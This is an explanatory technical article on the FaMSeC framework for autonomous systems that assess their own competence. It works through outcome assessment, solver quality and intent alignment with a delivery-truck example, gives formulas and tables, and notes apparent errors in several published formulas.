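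Giving model quality more weight helps little unless the weight is very large. If its weight is $w$ and the other four factors share the rest, the total is $0.9 - 0.8w$, so $w$ has to exceed 0.81 to bring the total below 0.25, where "very bad confidence" begins. Only one factor can have a weight that large, because the weights add up to one, so no fixed set of weights can guard against a fatal weakness in any one of the five factors. With most of the weight on model quality, for example, a truck with an accurate model and a 0.1 for solver quality would receive a high total.

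Taking the minimum distinguishes the two trucks, since one gets 0.1 and the other 0.74. But a truck with a single bad factor gets the same score as a truck that is bad at everything. A truck on its first run has a low score for past experience by definition, so using the minimum would discourage every new task, including easy ones. The lowest factor is also not always the source of the problem. In the unconverged example, outcome assessment was at the bottom of its scale, but the problem was in the planner.

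Taking the minimum also requires comparable scales, which the existing factors lack. Israelsen and colleagues score outcome assessment from −1 to 1 and solver quality from 0 to 2, where 1 means the planner is as good as the reference. A score of 0.8 is therefore very good for outcome assessment, but for solver quality it means the planner is worse than the reference.

A vector avoids these problems by keeping the factors separate. Israelsen and colleagues have reported outcome assessment and solver quality together in this way. However, users have to interpret the vector themselves, and they need to know that a high outcome score means little when the model quality score is low. Israelsen and colleagues mention that a summary could account for this one-way dependence, but they don't give a method. One possible method is to show the outcome score only when model quality and solver quality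 are both above a threshold, and otherwise to name the factor that fell short.

Conlon and colleagues make similar use of the dependence. Their robot monitors model quality while it works and recomputes outcome assessment when model quality drops below a threshold, so the supervisor receives a new forecast instead of one based on outdated predictions.

### Two factors without a full implementation

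According to Conlon and colleagues, only two of the five factors, outcome assessment and solver quality, had full, validated implementations before their work, which added a measure of model quality. The 2025 aircraft paper lists these three, but not intent alignment or past experience, as factors that software can evaluate quantitatively.

Israelsen and colleagues explain that assessment gets harder towards the start of the decision process. Planning and execution produce rewards, positions and times, which software can compare with a standard. Earlier, people decide which states, actions and rewards to include. These decisions express the user's intent and the designer's judgement, and they give software much less to measure.

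They divide intent alignment into coverage and correctness. Coverage is how fully the parts of the MDP describe everything relevant to the task. Correctness is how closely the preferences in the MDP match the user's. For example, a dispatcher may want the doughnuts to arrive uncrushed. If the states include only the positions of the truck and the gang, coverage is inadequate because no choice of rewards can make the truck avoid potholes. If the states include potholes but the penalty for hitting one is tiny, coverage is adequate but correctness is not.

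Existing methods could help assess correctness. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour, so a designer could apply it to an experienced driver's behaviour and compare the estimated rewards with the truck's own. The result would depend on how well the driver's behaviour reflected what the dispatcher wanted.

Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures coverage, but list properties that a measure should have. Adding a relevant state should raise the score, and removing one should lower it. The score should also be the same for any two MDPs that describe the task equally well, and infinitely many such MDPs exist for any task. The researchers suggest that an interface built on a language model might draw out the user's goals and check them. Some outside source like this seems necessary, because if a truck's MDP omits potholes,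 nothing in the MDP shows that they are missing.

Recent work on shared control, in which a person and a robot steer together, has produced partial measures of intent alignment. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) measures it as the proportion of time steps in which the robot's predicted goal matched the user's. Simple feedback to users was enough to raise this proportion and reduce the number of times the robot changed its prediction. The researchers could calculate the proportion because they knew each participant's goal. A truck on a real job would not have that information, so the measure is more suited to testing a design than to self-assessment.

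*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) is closer to what FaMSeC needs. Its vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, infers the user's goal and assigns a confidence to that inference. The researchers compare this confidence with how often the inference is right, and examine how it changes the robot's share of control. They assess the robot's confidence in its own capability separately, so a robot can have high confidence in the inferred goal and low confidence in its ability to achieve it, or the reverse. Both 2026 papers concern whether the robot has identified the right goal, which is a question of correctness, and do not address coverage.

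Israelsen and colleagues want the past experience factor to do more than count successes, which any system can do. It should draw on real attempts, in which the system used its model and plan together, and on related tasks and other systems' attempts. In their example, high fuel prices lead the gang to save petrol, either by giving up a chase after a fixed number of steps or by lying in ambush where escape is difficult. The truck's MDP includes neither habit, but the truck might learn of them from its own runs with other cargo, or from another delivery company, and adjust its confidence. Israelsen and colleagues propose that past experience could sometimes override model quality and solver quality, which rely more on prediction.

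The difficulty is deciding which earlier runs are relevant. Suppose the truck has completed 18 of its 20 deliveries, and both failures came on its only three night runs. Before another night delivery, its record is 18 out of 20 if all runs count and one out of three if only night runs do. The full record may be misleading, but three runs are too few to support much of a conclusion. The planner's rewards and transition probabilities do not determine how similar an earlier delivery must be to count. Israelsen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict this factor from gaps between the expected and computed values of the others, but they have not built one.

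### The proficiency dependency graph

A system might also detect that its goals are wrong by ruling out other explanations for its failures. *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* (Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, 2021) proposes this as part of a "proficiency dependency graph", which has six elements in three layers. The bottom layer contains the goal, the environment and the physical system. The middle layer contains the mechanism, which encodes the goal (as rewards, in an MDP), and the model, which contains the assumptions about how the environment and the system work. The outcome is at the top and depends on both the mechanism and the model.

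Two kinds of alignment connect the bottom and middle layers. Goal alignment means the mechanism matches the goal, and model alignment means the model matches the environment and the system. In FaMSeC, goal alignment corresponds roughly to the correctness part of intent alignment, and model alignment corresponds roughly to model quality.

Gautam and colleagues illustrate the diagnosis with a system that follows an optimal policy on a long mission. The system records each state, the action it took and the state that followed, then compares these records with the transition probabilities in its model. A large discrepancy indicates that the model is misaligned. If the records fit the model but a separate program for recognising completed tasks keeps reporting failure, the system concludes that its rewards do not match its goal. It then requests a human demonstration of the task and uses inverse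 reinforcement learning to derive new rewards.

This gives an operator a cause and a remedy, which a low score for intent alignment would not do by itself. But the inference works only if no other cause is possible, and FaMSeC includes two that the graph leaves out. The graph has no element for the quality of the planner's search. The example assumes an optimal policy, so the omission doesn't matter there. But a truck that planned with 50 simulations could fail repeatedly with a perfect model and perfect rewards, and the procedure would identify the rewards as the cause. It would do the same if the plan was optimal but the task was too hard because the gang held the only bridge. FaMSeC's solver quality and outcome assessment factors are meant to identify these two cases.

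The graph separates the physical system from the environment, whereas FaMSeC puts the truck's hardware and the road network together under context. Gautam and colleagues also ask researchers to state the span of any claim about proficiency, and propose a preposition for each span. A system is proficient "at" a goal if it can achieve it with one configuration in one environment, and "within" a range if it can achieve that goal with various configurations and in various environments. It is proficient "across" several goals if it can achieve them with one configuration in one environment, and "over" everything if goals, configurations and environments all vary.

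Israelsen and colleagues evaluate each factor for one combination of system, context and standard. A high score for a delivery in dry weather with all sensors working therefore supports a claim that the truck is proficient "at" that delivery. The dispatcher would need further assessments, in rain and with failed sensors, before she could call it proficient "within" the conditions it meets over a year.

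## Computing confidence from predicted outcomes

To compute outcome assessment, the truck's software simulates the plan many times, compares the results with the competence standard, and summarizes the comparison as a number between −1 and 1.

### From simulated runs to a score

The method of Israelsen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose an outcome $z$ to measure, expressed so that a larger value is always better. It could be the total reward or the number of minutes to spare before a deadline.
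2. Set the competence standard $z^*$, the lowest acceptable value of $z$.
3. Simulate the policy $N$ times from the same starting position and record the outcome $z_i$ of each run.
4. Average the amounts by which the runs exceed the standard and, separately, the amounts by which they fall short:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(z_i - z^*,\, 0), \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(z^* - z_i,\, 0).$$

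5. Report the score

$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}.$$

$U$ is the upper partial moment, $L$ is the lower partial moment, and $U/L$ is the partial-moment ratio. Both moments are averages over all $N$ runs, and a run that falls short of the standard adds zero to $U$. Each moment therefore depends on both how often runs land on its side of the standard and how far from the standard they land.

Suppose a plan gains 500 points with probability 0.6 and loses 2,000 with probability 0.4, and the standard is zero. Then $U = 0.6 \times 500 = 300$ and $L = 0.4 \times 2{,}000 = 800$, so the score is $-500/1{,}100$, or about −0.45. The plan is more likely to succeed than fail, but the score is negative because a failure loses four times as much as a success gains. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, a gain of 25 and a loss of 5 are equally likely, and the score is two thirds because the gain is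 larger.

The formula is a simplified form of a longer one. The ratio $U/L$ can be anything from zero to infinity, which makes it awkward to report. Taking its logarithm spreads it over the whole number line, with zero where gains and shortfalls balance, and a logistic curve then squeezes it between −1 and 1:

$$I_O = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-k \log (U/L)}} - 1 = \frac{U^k - L^k}{U^k + L^k}.$$

The constant $k$ sets the steepness of the curve, and $k = 1$ gives the formula in step 5. With $k = 2$, the score in the first example would be −0.75 instead of −0.45, so designers have to fix $k$ before anyone can compare two scores.

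An earlier version of the formula, in Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), lacks the logarithm. It gives the score as $2/(1 + e^{U/L}) - 1$, where $U$ and $L$ are integrals of the reward itself above and below the standard. With the paper's standard of zero, the lower integral is negative and the score can only lie between 0 and 1. Making the lower integral positive, as is usual, still gives the wrong result, because the score then lies between 0 and −1 and falls as the plan improves. The paper labels negative scores "bad" and "very bad", but the printed formula cannot produce them at that standard, so the mistake is probably in the write-up and not in the software.

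In the step 5 formula, $U - L$ is the mean outcome minus the standard, and $U + L$ is the average distance of the runs from the standard in either direction. The score is therefore positive exactly when the mean outcome exceeds the standard, and its size depends on how consistently the runs fall on one side.

The score is therefore 1 whenever no simulated run falls short of the standard, however small the margin. In Israelsen and colleagues' example, the delivery truck's slow route always earns 200 points, so it scores 1 against a standard of 199 and −1 against a standard of 201. They describe a score of 1 as certainty that the system will "vastly overperform", but the slow route beats the standard of 199 by only one point.

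The number of simulations matters most when failures are rare and severe. Israelsen and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 10,000 per delivery problem, while Conlon and colleagues ran 100 per task in 2022. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, 100 independent runs will include no disaster about 37 per cent of the time, giving a perfect score of 1. With 1,000 runs, the chance of missing the disaster is below one in 20,000. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of runs times the maximum run length.

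### Why the planner's expected reward is not enough

The planner already estimates the expected total reward $V(s)$, but a truck that judged its competence by whether this average exceeds some minimum would ignore the spread of results, including the worst ones. For example, the truck's slow and fast routes both average 200 points. Against a standard of zero, the slow route scores 1. The fast route earns 600 points on four runs in five and −1,400 on the other, so $U = 480$, $L = 280$ and the score is about 0.26.

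Israelsen and colleagues also argue that reward values have no fixed meaning for a user. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the truck would drive the same way, but its expected reward would rise from 200 to 2,000. Setting a minimum value for every state would also take a lot of work, and many states may never occur.

They therefore separate the planner's utility from what they call a meta-utility. The planner's utility must be simple enough to optimise, because the software uses it to find a policy. The meta-utility expresses how much an evaluator values the gap between the predicted and required outcomes. The evaluator can take the policy as given, so she can use a measure that would be hard to optimise, such as the partial-moment score.

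In the delivery example, the separation is incomplete because $z$ is the total reward. If the designers doubled the penalty for theft and the truck kept to the same route, its score would fall even though its chance of being robbed stayed the same. Measuring minutes or thefts directly would avoid this.

Israelsen and colleagues would also like the two utilities to rank policies in the same order, so that a policy with a higher expected reward gets a higher meta-utility. The partial-moment score does not meet this condition. If the fast route's successful runs earned 650 instead of 600, its average would be 240, above the slow route's 200, but it would score only 0.3, while the slow route would score 1. A measure that always agreed with the expected reward could add nothing to the ranking, so the condition is more useful as a rough check. A designer can deliberately make a good policy worse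 and confirm that the score falls.

Cumulative prospect theory is another possible basis for a meta-utility. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published it in 1992 to describe how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and usually weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They also overweight the probability of extreme outcomes and underweight that of average ones. A score based on the theory would need one function for how a user values each gain or loss and another for how she distorts probabilities.

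Israelsen and colleagues chose partial moments because estimating utility functions for individual users is difficult. Partial moments can be calculated from just the simulated outcomes and a standard, which acts as the reference point. A more general partial-moment ratio can reproduce typical prospect-theory utilities by raising gains and losses to different powers. The simpler version used for outcome assessment weights gains and losses equally, so equal chances of gaining and losing 100 points give a neutral score of zero, even though many people would reject that bet. If the dispatcher counted every shortfall double, the fast route's score would drop from 0.26 to about −0.08.

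In FaMSeC, the score informs the user but does not change the plan. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a simulated robot used its score to choose where to go. The robot had to carry cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid, past craters that damaged it and dust that disrupted its movement. It scored each goal and headed for the highest-scoring one. Over 100 attempts on unchanging maps, it made significantly more deliveries than a robot that chose goals at random.

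This is some evidence that the score ranks options sensibly, although the conditions were favourable. The robot knew where every obstacle was, and its world model used the same rules of movement as the test environment. When software picks the highest of several estimates, it also tends to pick one that is too high by chance, so the winning goal's score will usually be somewhat optimistic unless the robot recalculates it from new simulations.

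### Easy and hard road networks

Israelsen and colleagues tested outcome assessment on the delivery problem, setting the standard at zero total reward. The truck earns 1,000 points for arriving and loses 100 per step, so it meets this standard if it arrives within ten steps without being caught. They used value iteration to find the optimal policy, so poor planning could not cause a low score.

On a typical road network, 10,000 simulated runs formed two clusters, one for deliveries and one for thefts. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the score was below zero. The plan was the best available, so the researchers concluded that the roads and starting positions made the job hard.

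They then compared three networks, with 1,000 runs on each. In the hardest, the truck could not reach its destination without being caught, and the score indicated no chance of success. The second gave the truck a better chance of escape but only a few paths to the destination. Success depended on the gang moving the right way, and confidence remained low. The third had several escape routes and paths to the destination, and confidence was much higher. The software and rewards were the same throughout, so the differences in confidence came from the task.

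These results show that the score responds to difficulty as intended, but total reward poorly reflects what the dispatcher wants. Suppose one truck evades the gang for 25 steps and then delivers the doughnuts, while another loses its cargo to the gang on the fourth step. The late delivery earns 1,000 − 2,500 = −1,500 points, which makes it a larger failure than the theft, at −1,400. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the score in this example measures the truck's ability to arrive quickly and does not properly reflect its ability to avoid the gang.

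### Different plans with the same score

The partial-moment score can be the same for plans that a dispatcher would easily tell apart. A steady plan has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 point and a 1 per cent chance of losing 33. A long shot has a 1 per cent chance of gaining 297 points and a 99 per cent chance of losing 1. With a standard of zero, the steady plan has $U = 0.99$ and $L = 0.33$, while the long shot has $U = 2.97$ and $L = 0.99$. The ratio $U/L$ is 3 for both plans, so both score 0.5.

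Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive score can mean either likely small gains with a remote risk of large losses, or likely small losses with a remote chance of a very large gain. The score also does not reflect scale, so an even chance of gaining or losing 1 point gets the same score, zero, as an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000.

One of their suggested remedies is to change the order of the moments, which is the power $\alpha$ applied to each margin before averaging. The score described so far has order one. Order zero ignores the size of the margins and compares only how often runs land above and below the standard. Order two squares the margins, which gives the largest ones much more weight. Applying the formula in step 5 at each order gives these results:

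| Order | What the score compares | Steady plan | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | frequency of success and failure | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| 1 | average margins | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | average squared margins | −0.83 | above 0.99 |

Order two separates the plans, but it gives almost perfect confidence to the one that fails 99 times in 100. This may suit an investor looking for a rare windfall, but it would mislead a dispatcher who needs doughnuts on the shelf. Reporting order zero alongside order one would serve her better. The steady plan would then score 0.98 and 0.50, and the long shot −0.98 and 0.50.

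The names of these measures can cause confusion. Israelsen and colleagues call the order-zero ratio the "Omega ratio", a term from finance. In finance, it normally means the order-one ratio. The standard definition uses the cumulative distribution $F$, where $F(z)$ is the probability of an outcome no greater than $z$:

$$\Omega(z^*) = \frac{\int_{z^*}^{\infty} (1 - F(z))\,dz}{\int_{-\infty}^{z^*} F(z)\,dz}.$$

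Integrating by parts turns the numerator into $U$ and the denominator into $L$. In the example with a 60 per cent chance of gaining 500 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 2,000, the order-zero ratio is 1.5 and the finance version is 0.375. The plan looks good by the first ratio but bad by the second, so anyone comparing published Omega ratios needs to check their order.

The earlier literature on FaMSeC is also inconsistent about the order. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues described the score as comparing how much probability lies on each side of the minimum acceptable reward, which is order zero. Their later formula uses order one.

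### Ranked outcomes

Some outcomes have no natural numerical margin. The dispatcher may know that she prefers a late delivery to a theft, but not by how many points. Generalized outcome assessment, or GOA, handles such cases by sorting the possible results into ranked classes. Every result belongs to exactly one class, and $z$ becomes the number of the class. If $P(z)$ is the share of simulated runs in class $z$, Israelsen and colleagues give the moments as

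$$U = \sum_{z \geq z^*} (z - z^* + 1)\,P(z), \qquad L = \sum_{z < z^*} (z^* - z)\,P(z).$$

The extra 1 in $U$ is there because the class at the standard is acceptable. Without it, runs that just meet the standard would add nothing to the upper moment.

Suppose the truck's possible results, from worst to best, are theft (0), a safe return without delivering (1), late delivery (2) and delivery on time (3). The simulations give them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If the dispatcher will accept a late delivery, $z^* = 2$ and

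$$U = 1 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.3, \qquad L = 2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.3.$$

The score is $1.0/1.6$, or about 0.63. If only on-time delivery is acceptable, then $z^* = 3$, $U$ falls to 0.5, $L$ rises to 0.8, and the score drops to about −0.23.

With two classes, failure (0) and success (1), and a standard of 1, $U$ is the probability of success $p$ and $L$ is $1 - p$. The score is then $2p - 1$, so a 90 per cent chance of success gives 0.8. In their 2024 paper, Conlon and colleagues report GOA on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to the score and halving the result converts it to that scale and gives $U/(U+L)$, which for two classes is $p$. Users can then read it as the probability of success, and engineers can check it against how often the system succeeds.

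With more than two classes, the converted score is no longer a probability. In the four-class example, when late delivery is acceptable, the score is about 0.81, which is only coincidentally close to the 0.8 chance of an acceptable result. When only on-time delivery is acceptable, the score is 0.38, while the chance of success is 0.5.

GOA also requires more than a ranking, because its formula treats each step between neighbouring classes as equally large. The difference between a theft and a safe return counts the same as the difference between a late delivery and one on time. The number of classes therefore affects the result. If the designer splits late deliveries into "very late", with probability 0.1, and "slightly late", with probability 0.2, and the dispatcher accepts both, the score rises from 0.63 to 0.74, although neither the truck nor the dispatcher's requirements have changed.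 Designers should therefore agree on the classes with the user before running the simulations.

GOA can combine several concerns in one ranking, as this example does with theft and lateness, or the software can score each concern separately. In 2023, Conlon and colleagues set one threshold per outcome, such as craters hit or packages delivered. With separate scores, the dispatcher could see that the truck is likely to avoid the gang but unlikely to arrive on time, which she couldn't tell from a combined score. She still couldn't tell how often both go well on the same run, so she might also want a score for meeting all her requirements at once.

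### Who sets the standard, and what happens when it changes

Israelsen and colleagues warn that finding people who can set the standard knowledgeably and without bias could take a lot of work. They did not test this in their experiments, because they set the standard at zero themselves. Conlon and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a user would choose the threshold in real operations, but they also fixed it at zero for their study.

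A dispatcher would struggle to choose a minimum total reward, because she would have to know how the designers had balanced time against theft. She could more easily set a limit in familiar units. Conlon and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a task finished within 60 seconds, so a forecast of 65 seconds is too slow and one of 45 is better than required.

Users can also set the standard by asking a question. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) simulated a jointed arm that pushes a ball to a target. For one starting position, they took 100 forecast runs and recorded several outcomes, including the ball's arrival time and highest speed. A user who asked whether the ball would arrive within 15 seconds would get the answer "83% confidence", and one who asked whether it would go faster than 0.8 metres per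 second would get a 4% chance. Both answers came from the same runs, so the system did not need to plan or forecast again for each question.

Whoever sets the standard can change the score without changing the truck. Calculating the score for a range of standards produces a confidence profile, which makes this visible. Here is the profile for the truck's two routes, using total reward:

| Standard $z^*$ | Slow route, score | Fast route, score | Fast route, chance of meeting the standard |
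|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 80% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 80% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 80% |
| 300 | −1.00 | −0.17 | 80% |
| 500 | −1.00 | −0.65 | 80% |

The slow route always earns 200 points, so its score drops from 1 to −1 once the standard rises above 200. The fast route's score declines gradually as the standard rises, although its chance of meeting the standard stays at 80 per cent throughout. A supplier could therefore make the fast route look better by lowering the standard from 0 to −500 and reporting a score of 0.66 instead of 0.26.

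The profile also shows how the choice of route depends on the minimum the dispatcher sets. The slow route scores higher for minimums up to 200 points, and the fast route does beyond that. A dispatcher who is unsure of her exact minimum might only need to know whether it is above or below 200.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest such profiles and cite Acharya and colleagues as an example. Acharya and colleagues actually present outcome histograms and answers at single thresholds, but a designer could build a profile from those histograms by repeating the calculation at each threshold.

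Even with a profile, the dispatcher still has to decide how often the truck must achieve an acceptable run, because the standard $z^*$ defines only what counts as acceptable. If she will tolerate at most one theft in ten runs, she needs the predicted frequency of theft, which cannot be calculated from the total-reward score. At some standards, the fast route scores well above zero even though its 20 per cent risk of theft is twice her limit.

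## Rating a planner when the best plan is unknown

Solver quality should ideally compare the planner's work with the best any planner could do on the same task, to distinguish a bad plan from a dangerous road network.

Researchers sometimes know the best plan. For example, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) scores a successful plan by dividing the length of the shortest possible plan by the length of the agent's plan, so a ten-step plan scores 0.8 if the shortest has eight steps. Scoring the truck this way would require the optimal policy $\pi^*$, but a truck that could compute $\pi^*$ in time would follow it instead of using an approximate planner. Israelsen and colleagues therefore use a strong but imperfect planner as the reference, and predict how well it would do instead of running it on every job.

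### What to compare

Planners can differ so much that their policies have little in common. Israelsen and colleagues want a measure that reflects competence at the current task, works across types of planner, and extends to tasks the planner has never tried. They consider three candidate measures.

One option is to compare the values that two planners assign to each state. In theory, a state's value under the best policy doesn't depend on who calculates it, so a discrepancy reveals an error. But value iteration assigns a value to every state, while tree search leaves most of them out. Other planners may divide the map into different states, so their values can't be compared state by state.

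Another measure is coverage, the share of states and actions for which a planner has worked out what to do. Coverage doesn't reliably indicate the quality of a plan. Tree search has low coverage by design and can still plan well, while value iteration stopped too early covers every state but may choose badly in most of them.

Israelsen and colleagues rate a planner by the distribution of total rewards from its policy. Software can simulate a policy from any kind of planner many times and record the total reward of each run. The simulations take time, though usually less than finding the policy did, and the truck's outcome assessment requires them anyway. Other outcomes could replace total reward, but total reward is close to what most planners try to maximise.

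### A trusted solver and a model of its results

The method uses a "trusted solver" as the reference and calls the planner on the truck the "candidate". The trusted solver can use more time, memory and processing power than the truck has. Most of the work happens before the truck goes into service:

1. The designers generate a set of training tasks, such as road networks of different sizes.
2. The trusted solver plans a route for each one, and software simulates the resulting policy and records the total rewards.
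3. The designers train a surrogate model, a cheap substitute for an expensive calculation, to predict the mean and standard deviation of those rewards from features of the task.

When a new delivery comes in, three quick steps remain:

4. The candidate plans the delivery, and software simulates its policy to find the mean and standard deviation of its rewards.
5. The surrogate model predicts the mean and standard deviation that the trusted solver would have achieved.
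6. Software compares the two distributions and converts the difference into a score.

The truck never has to run the trusted solver on the new map. Israelsen and colleagues defend using an imperfect reference by analogy with people, who can often judge their own limits at a task without knowing the best way to do it.

### From two distributions to one score

The comparison starts with the Hellinger distance $H$, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. If both are normal distributions (bell curves), with means $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ and standard deviations $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_C$ for the trusted solver and the candidate, then

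$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_T\sigma_C}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_C)^2}{4(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2)}\right).$$

Suppose the surrogate predicts that the trusted solver would average 1,000 points on a delivery, and the candidate averages 600 in simulation. Both have a standard deviation of 200. The square root is then 1 and the exponential is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, so $H^2$ is about 0.39 and $H$ is about 0.63.

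This distance lacks two things that the score needs. It has no direction, so a candidate that averaged 1,400 would be just as far from the trusted solver as one that averaged 600. It also has no sense of scale. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of two planners that average 1 and 2 points with hardly any variation. Their distributions barely overlap, so $H$ is close to 1, but if rewards on other tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000, the difference is trivial. They therefore add a sign and a scaling factor:

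$$M = \operatorname{sgn}(\mu_C - \mu_T)\left(\frac{|\mu_C-\mu_T|}{r_H-r_L}\right)^{\kappa} H.$$

$r_H$ and $r_L$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the surrogate's training data. The researchers set the exponent $\kappa$ to 0.5 because it gave reasonable results. If the rewards in the example span 4,000 points, the gap of 400 is 0.1 of the range. The square root of 0.1 is about 0.32, and $M$ is about −0.20.

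A logistic curve then converts $M$ into the solver quality score $I_S$, between 0 and 2:

$$I_S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5M}}.$$

The example gives 0.54. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the candidate is as good as the trusted solver, and a score near 2 is supposed to mean that it is much better.

The square root makes the score sensitive to small gaps. In the example with averages of 1 and 2 points, the gap is one part in 2,000, yet the weaker planner scores 0.94. A dispatcher could read that as a 6 per cent shortfall. With $\kappa = 1$ the score would be 0.999, but large gaps would also count for less.

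### Two mistakes in the printed formula

The formulas above differ from the ones Israelsen and colleagues printed in 2024. Their version takes the sign from $\mu_T - \mu_C$, which is positive when the candidate is worse, and divides $M$ by 5 where the formula above multiplies by 5. Both details change the result in the example:

| Sign taken from | $M$ divided by 5 | $M$ multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
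| trusted mean minus candidate mean (as printed in 2024) | 1.02 | 1.46 |
| candidate mean minus trusted mean | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The printed sign must be wrong, because the same paper describes a score of 0 as meaning the candidate is much less competent. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues has the right sign but omits the absolute value in the scaling factor, so its formula takes the square root of a negative number whenever the candidate is worse. The later paper added the absolute value but reversed the sign.

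The formula in both papers divides by 5, which conflicts with their text and results. Both papers state that the score levels off when $M$ is near 1 or −1. It levels off there, at 1.99 and 0.01, if the formula multiplies by 5 instead, but division gives only 1.10 and 0.90. A planner whose average fell short of the reference's by the entire range of rewards would therefore still appear nearly as good.

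The published numbers also fit multiplication. In a table of made-up examples, one candidate scores 0.667 when the reward range is 5, and the text describes it as only marginally worse than the trusted solver. Division would give 0.667 only if the gap between the averages were at least 12 times the reward range. The software that produced the results therefore probably multiplied by 5, and anyone who implements the printed formula will get scores bunched around 1.

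### Search depth on a small and a large map

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score with tree search, because they could make the planner better or worse by changing its settings. The main setting was depth, the number of moves the search looks ahead. The truck earned 2,000 points for arriving, lost 2,000 if the gang caught it, and lost 200 per step. It reached the intended junction 70 per cent of the time and otherwise went to a different neighbouring one.

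On a map with 13 junctions, the trusted reference solver was a planner with a depth of 9, meaning it looked 9 moves ahead. Planners with depths of 6 to 10 scored about the same as the reference, and those with depths of 1 to 3 scored much lower. On a map with 45 junctions, the reference had a depth of 25, and of the other depths tested only 22 and 28 matched it. Depths 7 and 10 did very badly there, although similar depths had been fully adequate on the small map. A designer who had tested the truck only in a small town would have had no reason to expect this, but a dispatcher could use solver quality to spot the problem before the truck's first run in a larger town.

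Looking further ahead did not always help. On the large map, a planner that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the intermediate planners saw far enough to notice the gang but not far enough to find a way past it, so they hesitated and lost points at every step. (A score of 0.83 is further evidence against dividing by 5, since it would need a gap of nearly three times the reward range.)

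These two experiments tested the comparison but not the prediction, because the researchers ran the trusted solver on both maps instead of using the surrogate. They used the surrogate in two further experiments on the small map, which varied how reliably the truck went where it steered. The stated reference had depth 8. A planner of depth 3 scored slightly above the reference when steering worked a quarter of the time, and slightly below it when steering worked three quarters of the time. A planner of depth 1 was moderately worse in the first case and much worse in the second. This makes sense, because planning ahead helps less when the truck seldom goes where it steers.

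However, the depth of the trusted solver used as the reference in these experiments is uncertain, because the appendix on the surrogate's training gives it as 3, not 8. If the appendix is correct, the experiments compared the depth-3 candidate with predictions for a planner much like itself, so a score close to 1 provides little evidence about whether the method can detect a weaker planner.

The surrogate was also useful to designers. Its predictions showed that the trusted solver's results became volatile when the truck moved as steered less than 90 per cent of the time. Below about 65 per cent, changing how widely the search explored would do little to improve them. Israelsen and colleagues conclude that a designer whose truck must work in such conditions should adjust other settings or choose a different type of planner.

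### When the trusted solver is poor

A score of 1 means only that the candidate matches the reference. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues accepted that the trusted solver used as the reference "may be optimal, or it may be abysmal", and that it would probably do very badly on some tasks. By 2024 they asked for a "fairly good" one, because a poor reference can inflate scores. The planner of depth 10, for example, did badly on the large map. If the designers had chosen it as the reference there, an equally bad candidate would have scored 1, and the planner that looked one move ahead would probably have scored above 1.

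A score above 1 is a warning about the trusted solver, because no planner can have a higher average reward than the optimal policy. If candidates often beat the solver by more than chance variation in the simulations would explain, the designers need a better solver. But the warning doesn't appear when both planners have the same weakness, for example if neither searches far enough ahead to account for the gang blocking the only bridge.

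Designers can reduce this risk by using exact solutions where they are feasible to compute. The largest training map had 35 junctions, which gives 1,225 combinations of truck and gang positions, few enough for value iteration to solve. Israelsen and colleagues list value iteration as a possible trusted solver, but they trained their surrogate on tree search, with a depth chosen to handle the widest variety of deliveries on modest computing power. With exact solutions, a score of 1 on a small map would have meant that the plan was about as good as possible. The problem would remain on maps too large to solve exactly, where the dispatcher most needs the score.

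### Rewards with two peaks

The truck's rewards rarely follow a normal distribution. The fast route, for example, earns either 600 or −1,400 points, with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 800. A normal distribution with those figures peaks at 200 points, a result the route never produces. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be "a stretch", but find that it often captures enough useful information.

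Some simple cases support them. If a candidate raises the risk of theft on this route from 20 to 30 per cent, the Hellinger distance is 0.08 when calculated exactly and 0.11 with normal distributions. The researchers also give a version for histograms, but it can do worse. Suppose the candidate's route has the same risk of theft but takes one step longer, so that it earns 500 or −1,500 points. With narrow bins, the two histograms don't overlap, so the distance is 1. Over a reward range of 4,000 points, the candidate would score 0.62, whereas the normal approximation gives a more reasonable 0.98.

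Both versions have a more serious flaw. The scaling factor is zero whenever the two averages are equal, so the score is exactly 1 however much the distributions differ. The safe slow route also averages 200 points, so a planner that chose the fast route would score 1 against a trusted solver that chose the slow one. Israelsen and colleagues say a score of 1 means the distributions are identical, which is untrue here. The score is defensible if solver quality concerns only the planner's own objective, since both routes meet that objective equally well. But a dispatcher worried about theft needs outcome assessment to see the difference between the routes.

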